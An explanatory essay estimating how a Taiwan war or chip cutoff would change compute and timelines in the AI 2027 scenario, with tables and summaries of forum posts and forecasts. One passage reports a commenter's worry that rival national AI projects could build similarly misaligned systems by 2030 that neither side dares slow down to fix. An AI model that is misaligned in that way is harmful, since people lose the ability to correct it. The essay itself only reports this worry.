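Dean's forecast that a wafer shortage was very unlikely before the end of 2027 already needs some correction. Dean expected AI chips to use no more than about 40 percent of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometer capacity but, like Aschenbrenner, had pooled the 3-nanometer lines, which were full by 2026, with older ones. Yet CNAS reports faster production growth than Dean assumed, so a cutoff would do more damage than one would estimate from these numbers.

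### What a cutoff in 2027 would do

The following example uses figures from *AI 2027* and Dean to estimate what would happen if the world lost 80 percent of its new AI chips from the beginning of 2027. The example itself does not appear in either source.

Only 12 million of the expected 60 million H100-equivalents would arrive that year, bringing the world's stock from 40 million to 52 million by the end of the year. If the stock in Dean's forecast grew at a steady percentage rate, it would have reached that level around April 2027, more than eight months earlier.

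| H100-equivalents | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| World, as forecast and then growing 2.25 times | 100 million | 225 million |
| World, after the cutoff | 52 million | 77 million |
| OpenBrain, with 20% and no cutoff | 20 million | 45 million |
| OpenBrain, with 20% after the cutoff | 10.4 million | 15.4 million |
| OpenBrain, with 50% after the cutoff | 26 million | 38.5 million |

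With its 20 percent share of the world's compute, OpenBrain would have 10.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 20 million. DeepCent would have at most 10 million, or 10 percent of the world total originally forecast, and only if China lost nothing. In that case, the hawks would have nearly erased OpenBrain's advantage.

But China would probably lose some compute. Suppose DeepCent began 2027 with 4 million H100-equivalents and the cutoff meant it lost access to Nvidia chips, which made up nearly half of China's new compute in the year to mid-2026. It would end the year with about 7 million. OpenBrain would then have about one and a half times as much compute as DeepCent instead of twice as much. China would still narrow the gap, but by much less than the hawks might hope.

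The American takeover plan would at first more than reverse that gain. OpenBrain would have half of the world's remaining compute, or 26 million H100-equivalents, which is more than it would have had with no war and no takeover. The increase would come from combining the companies' compute, which the government does in peacetime in the slowdown ending. Without a war, half of the forecast 100 million H100-equivalents would be 50 million.

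The benefit of this one-time transfer would also run out around the middle of 2028, when OpenBrain would fall behind its peacetime path. If the world's stock would otherwise have grown to 2.25 times its size in 2028, it would have gained 125 million H100-equivalents. Losing 80 percent of that gain would leave 25 million and bring the total to 77 million. OpenBrain's half would be 38.5 million, less than the 45 million it would have had on trend with its original 20 percent share.

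Several assumptions affect these results:

- The cutoff starts on January 1, 2027, lasts through 2028 and takes effect at once. Chips already in warehouses or on ships would soften the first months.
- The 80 percent is the story's minimum figure for TSMC's share of American AI chips, applied here to the whole world. It treats the company's plants in Arizona as lost too. That is too pessimistic if their chips no longer need to go to Taiwan for packaging.
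- No installed chips break down, and the war doesn't damage any data centers.
- OpenBrain keeps 20 percent of world compute unless the government intervenes. Dean has the leading company reaching that share only late in 2027, so OpenBrain might do somewhat worse.
- DeepCent has the 10 percent that *AI 2027* gives it in August. Dean puts Chinese AGI development at 12 percent by the end of the year.

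The growth rate for 2028 is probably too high. Dean expects a shortage of wafers to slow growth in chip production after 2027 from 1.65 times a year to around 1.25 times. At the lower rate, OpenBrain would have about 36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028 after a cutoff and a takeover, compared with 40 million in peacetime. This gap is smaller than at the higher rate, but the takeover still would not make up for two years of lost chips.

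The starting date matters more. The hawks are still arguing in August 2027, when most of that year's chips have already arrived. If the cutoff began on September 1, the world would end the year with roughly 79 million H100-equivalents, and OpenBrain's 20 percent would be about 16 million. That is a fifth less than it would otherwise have in December, when superintelligence arrives in the race ending. The loss would hurt OpenBrain because a shortage of compute for experiments is already limiting its research by September. But to do much more damage in time, the hawks would have needed to win the argument in mid-2026, when Party members first raise the idea of a blockade.

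All of this depends on the story's very fast schedule. "AI 2027" treats that schedule as uncertain and says the progress it describes in 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long. Its notes, included in a partial copy that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission, give median dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of a company's best programmer faster and more cheaply. It arrives in March 2027 in the story, but the individual median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2030. On those later dates, a cutoff that began in January 2027 would have years to take effect before AI could automate its own development. By the end of 2028, the cutoff would leave the world with about a third of the compute it would have had on trend.

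## Scenarios and arguments in which the war comes first

In *AI 2027*, Chinese officials consider acting against Taiwan because American companies have more chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI forecasters, criticizes most forecasts for similarly assuming that a war over Taiwan would be about AI. It argues that China could act for other reasons, and before the Chinese or American government takes AGI seriously.

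The post claims no expertise on China and doesn't argue that war is likely. But China is building up its forces quickly, including specialized landing barges and civilian ferries modified for military use. Its leaders may see the next few years as their best opportunity, before slower growth and a demographic crisis weaken China relative to the United States. Xi Jinping, who was 72 when the post appeared, may also want to take Taiwan in his lifetime. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, traders at the time gave a 22 percent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. The post calls 22 percent a bit high. Neither figure seems to count blockades.

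The objection is stronger if AGI is further away. The author accepts that when AGI seemed likely in 2027, there was little time for an unrelated war to break out first. But around the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released a new forecasting model. On Lifland's median settings, it predicted automated coding in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034. One of the forecasters replied that this was a misleading summary of the team's views, and the author changed the post to refer only to some of them.

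According to the post, forecasters can leave a war out of their models, but they should say so and estimate how likely one is. Its example of the usual approach is a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan only in 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects.

### How long the delay might last

The post cites two very different estimates of the damage. According to a report that it links to but doesn't name, other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. According to a 2022 discussion, world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. A commenter thought the second estimate was now too pessimistic because TSMC's first Arizona fab is already running.

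The two estimates may be compatible, because they measure different things. Samsung or Intel could match TSMC's technology long before anyone replaced its output. New fabs also need engineers who can keep the share of defective chips low, and many of the best engineers for this are in Taiwan. TSMC's rivals depend on Taiwanese suppliers too.

Neither figure is an estimate of how long AGI would be delayed. *AI 2027* claims that about half of AI progress comes from more compute and half from better algorithms, which allows a rough estimate. If a war stopped all new chips while work on algorithms continued as before, AI would progress at half speed during the cutoff. A 20-month cutoff would then set AI back by up to 10 months, assuming the chip supply eventually resumed its old growth. The following table applies this calculation, which isn't from the post, to different dates for AGI.

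| AGI was due | 20-month cutoff | 5-year cutoff | 15-year cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months after the war began | 6 months late | 6 months late | 6 months late |
| 2 years after | 10 months late | 2 years late | 2 years late |
| 5 years after | 10 months late | 2.5 years late | 5 years late |

The top row is probably too high, because most of the chips for a system six months away would already be running. Research on algorithms also needs compute, so the bottom row could be too low.

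A war would delay AI progress less once AI systems do the research themselves. If they made algorithms improve ten times as fast, new chips would account for only about one eleventh of total progress, and losing them would delay a system that was ten months away by about a month. This probably understates the delay, since automated researchers run on chips and need more of them for experiments. Even so, a long cutoff in chip supply slows progress far more if it begins several years before AI automates research than if it begins afterwards.

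Military spending on AI could offset some of the delay. Traders in a small play-money market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, put the chance that this boost would outweigh the loss of chips at 18 percent.

### An invasion in 2026

Three days after *AI 2027* came out, the LessWrong user Yitz (2025) published *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, an alternative scenario in which China invades Taiwan before AI can automate research. Yitz accepts most of *AI 2027*'s technical assumptions but changes the politics. Yitz presents the story as semi-plausible, not as the most likely future, and calls the title somewhat tongue-in-cheek.

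In one scenario, a trade war causes a depression in 2025, and many AI companies collapse. By early 2026 the United States has lost most of its supply of Taiwanese chips, and OpenBrain is scavenging old ones. China, which relies on older and smuggled chips, invades late that year. The United States stays out of the war. TSMC's engineers destroy their factory to keep China from taking it, and replacing it will take more than four years.

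The American president then limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may use, to leave some for essential purposes other than AI, while China pools all the chips it has. In early 2027 DeepCent trains a model called A1 that is somewhat better than its best human researcher overall, but only as good as a talented human at the frontier of AI research. The training run occupies most of the company's servers for more than 90 days, so there is little room for a larger one. By the end of *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, progress has become very slow, and AI safety campaigners hope for a treaty to limit new fabs.

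Other things besides the invasion hold AI back in this story. The trade war has already cut off most American chips, and the president's order restricts OpenBrain further. DeepCent's researchers believe they could still make AI about a hundred times more efficient, which would be worth more than five years of the hardware growth in Dean's forecast. But they don't get there quickly, because thousands of copies of A1 think too much alike. Together they are about as useful as ten extremely fast colleagues, and they only triple the speed of research. One commenter, mishka, called the assumption that the copies would be so similar very questionable. If they could think more independently, DeepCent might have an intelligence explosion on the chips it already had.

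Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, replied about a month later in two comments under Yitz's post. He agreed that the loss of Taiwan's chip production could plausibly keep AGI from arriving by 2027, but complained that the story ended too soon. He asked what would happen in 2028 and 2029, and when AGI would arrive. His team had offered prizes for alternative scenarios, and he wrote that this one was the best so far but not yet good enough, mainly because it ended early. He did not estimate how likely such a war was or how long it would delay AGI.

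### Would the United States keep its lead?

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* tentatively suggests that the United States could keep a good part of its compute advantage if a war cut off Taiwan's chips, because China also gets many of its chips from there. In a war, the United States would almost certainly block chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling, while American companies would still have TSMC's Arizona fab and whatever Intel could make. Chinese fabs would probably keep running unless the United States bombed them, but they are not yet very competitive. If the two countries disabled each other's fabs, the United States might still keep its lead because it has more chips installed.

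StanislavKrym, another LessWrong user, was more pessimistic. In a reply to Kokotajlo under Yitz's scenario, Krym suggested that after Taiwan was destroyed, the two countries' merged AI projects could produce similarly capable and similarly misaligned systems by 2030, and that neither country could then risk slowing down to fix them.

A war might lead Washington to merge the AI companies much earlier than in *AI 2027*. As a commenter on *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* pointed out, the government would then have no more compute to give OpenBrain when it needed to slow down. That would rule out the scenario's slowdown ending, which depends on OpenBrain's lead and on the government still being able to give it rivals' compute.

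*AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post, imagines a war over Taiwan alongside those in Ukraine and Iran. In its scenario, China gains control of the island, economic warfare bursts the American AI bubble, and Chinese AI leads the world by 2030 or earlier. One commenter had the same worry, that if the two sides had roughly equal compute, neither would have "a lead to burn" on safety. Another replied that a world war would badly delay both countries, since it would end trade between them and might destroy their power grids. Both commenters could be right, because safety researchers might get several more years even if neither government would dare to stop and wait for their results.

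An amateur simulation on LessWrong tries to quantify the shrinking US lead, using growth rates its author derived from *AI 2027*. In May 2025, OpenBrain has about nine times as much compute as DeepCent. OpenBrain's compute then grows by a factor of 3.4 a year and DeepCent's by a factor of 5. Each company's compute also jumps by a factor of 2.5 when the government merges domestic rivals into it, which happens to DeepCent in May 2026 and to OpenBrain when China invades Taiwan. The invasion cuts OpenBrain's supply of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18. In January 2027, China steals an American model, which makes the two companies' AI equally good.

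The result depends on how much compute matters. If progress rises with the square root of a company's compute, the United States keeps a lead of eight months after an invasion in November 2026, or three months after one in March 2026. Without the theft, it stays comfortably ahead. If progress rises in direct proportion to compute, DeepCent catches up during 2028 after either invasion. The author concludes that any further trouble for the United States could make a slowdown impossible.

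The simulation's weakest assumption is that DeepCent's compute would keep growing fivefold a year after an invasion, even though, according to the accompanying text, both countries would have to rely on domestic chips. With the larger cut to OpenBrain's supply, the formulas show DeepCent adding about six times as much compute as OpenBrain in the year after a November 2026 invasion and ending that year with almost as much in total. If DeepCent added only half that amount, OpenBrain would still have nearly twice DeepCent's compute. A loss of that size is realistic, since more than half of China's new compute in *AI 2027* comes from smuggled or legally imported chips.

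Krym's own estimate, in the reply to Kokotajlo, has a similar problem. It assumes that the United States would make no chips while China kept adding them at a steady rate, which Krym admitted was oversimplified. These models show how a war could take away the American lead, but mostly because they assume that the war would not hurt China's supply.

### A blockade that ends in a deal

China could also reduce the American lead without stopping chip production. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* calls this a major risk. Beijing might blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands, then use the fabs as leverage. To end the crisis, Washington might loosen its export controls or let China have technology from TSMC or ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. An American government that didn't take AGI seriously might think it was giving up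 little, or even opening a market for American companies.

One blogger, who also claims little expertise, imagined such a crisis in more detail. In April 2028 the Chinese navy surrounds Taiwan and inspects every ship that leaves, while aircraft must land on the mainland for inspection before flying on. Taiwan complies, its trade falls by only about 5 percent, and the United States responds with sanctions but not force. After six months of talks, Taiwan recognizes Beijing's sovereignty and gives it a veto over new laws in return for ten more years of self-government. China lets restricted chips through but hints that it may not always do so. The blogger gives a 25 percent chance of a negotiated agreement without casualties, and admits confusion about who would get the chips afterwards.

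The fabs keep running in this scenario, so AI development would hardly slow down. If Beijing later demanded a share of the chips, China would gain compute that would otherwise go to the United States. The American lead would shrink, and the United States would have no extra time before AGI.

### The forecasters' new dates

The case for expecting the war first has weakened since the start of 2026, because the forecasters now expect AI to automate research sooner. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as an AI so useful for software engineering that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

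The forecast dates moved only slightly over the summer. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they were somewhat more confident in their forecasts because three ways of predicting when the automated coder would arrive gave similar answers. They judged that events were moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds in November, after the research organization METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, largely because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that would let a company do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AGI, here meaning AI that outperforms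 top experts at virtually all tasks, arrives before 2028.

If the forecasters are right, and so are the American officials who think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, AI will automate research before any invasion, and losing Taiwan's chips will cause relatively little delay. A blockade could still come earlier. If one stopped all new chips in January 2027, a superhuman AI researcher due that September would arrive at most eight months late, according to the half-speed calculation.

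The new dates could easily be wrong. Lifland and colleagues published them in a hurry and warned that the modeling might contain errors. Their model had given very low odds to the speedup that METR's estimate implied, and they couldn't confidently explain why. If the superhuman AI researcher is delayed until 2030, a war in 2028 would again come first.

China's leaders may not be paying much attention to AGI yet, which fits the LessWrong objection that they could go to war over Taiwan for other reasons. In *AI 2027*, China wakes up to AGI in mid-2026. In August of that year, the AI Futures Project wrote that this did not seem to have happened, though it noted that its members aren't China experts.

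The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that AI companies will go as fast as is technically feasible. The group gives government intervention as an example of what this assumption excludes, but doesn't specify whether a war that cut off chips is excluded too. It has added a simulation of the leading company's training run to its model, partly to test policies that would reduce the compute available for AI, and could use the same simulation to estimate the effect of losing TSMC.
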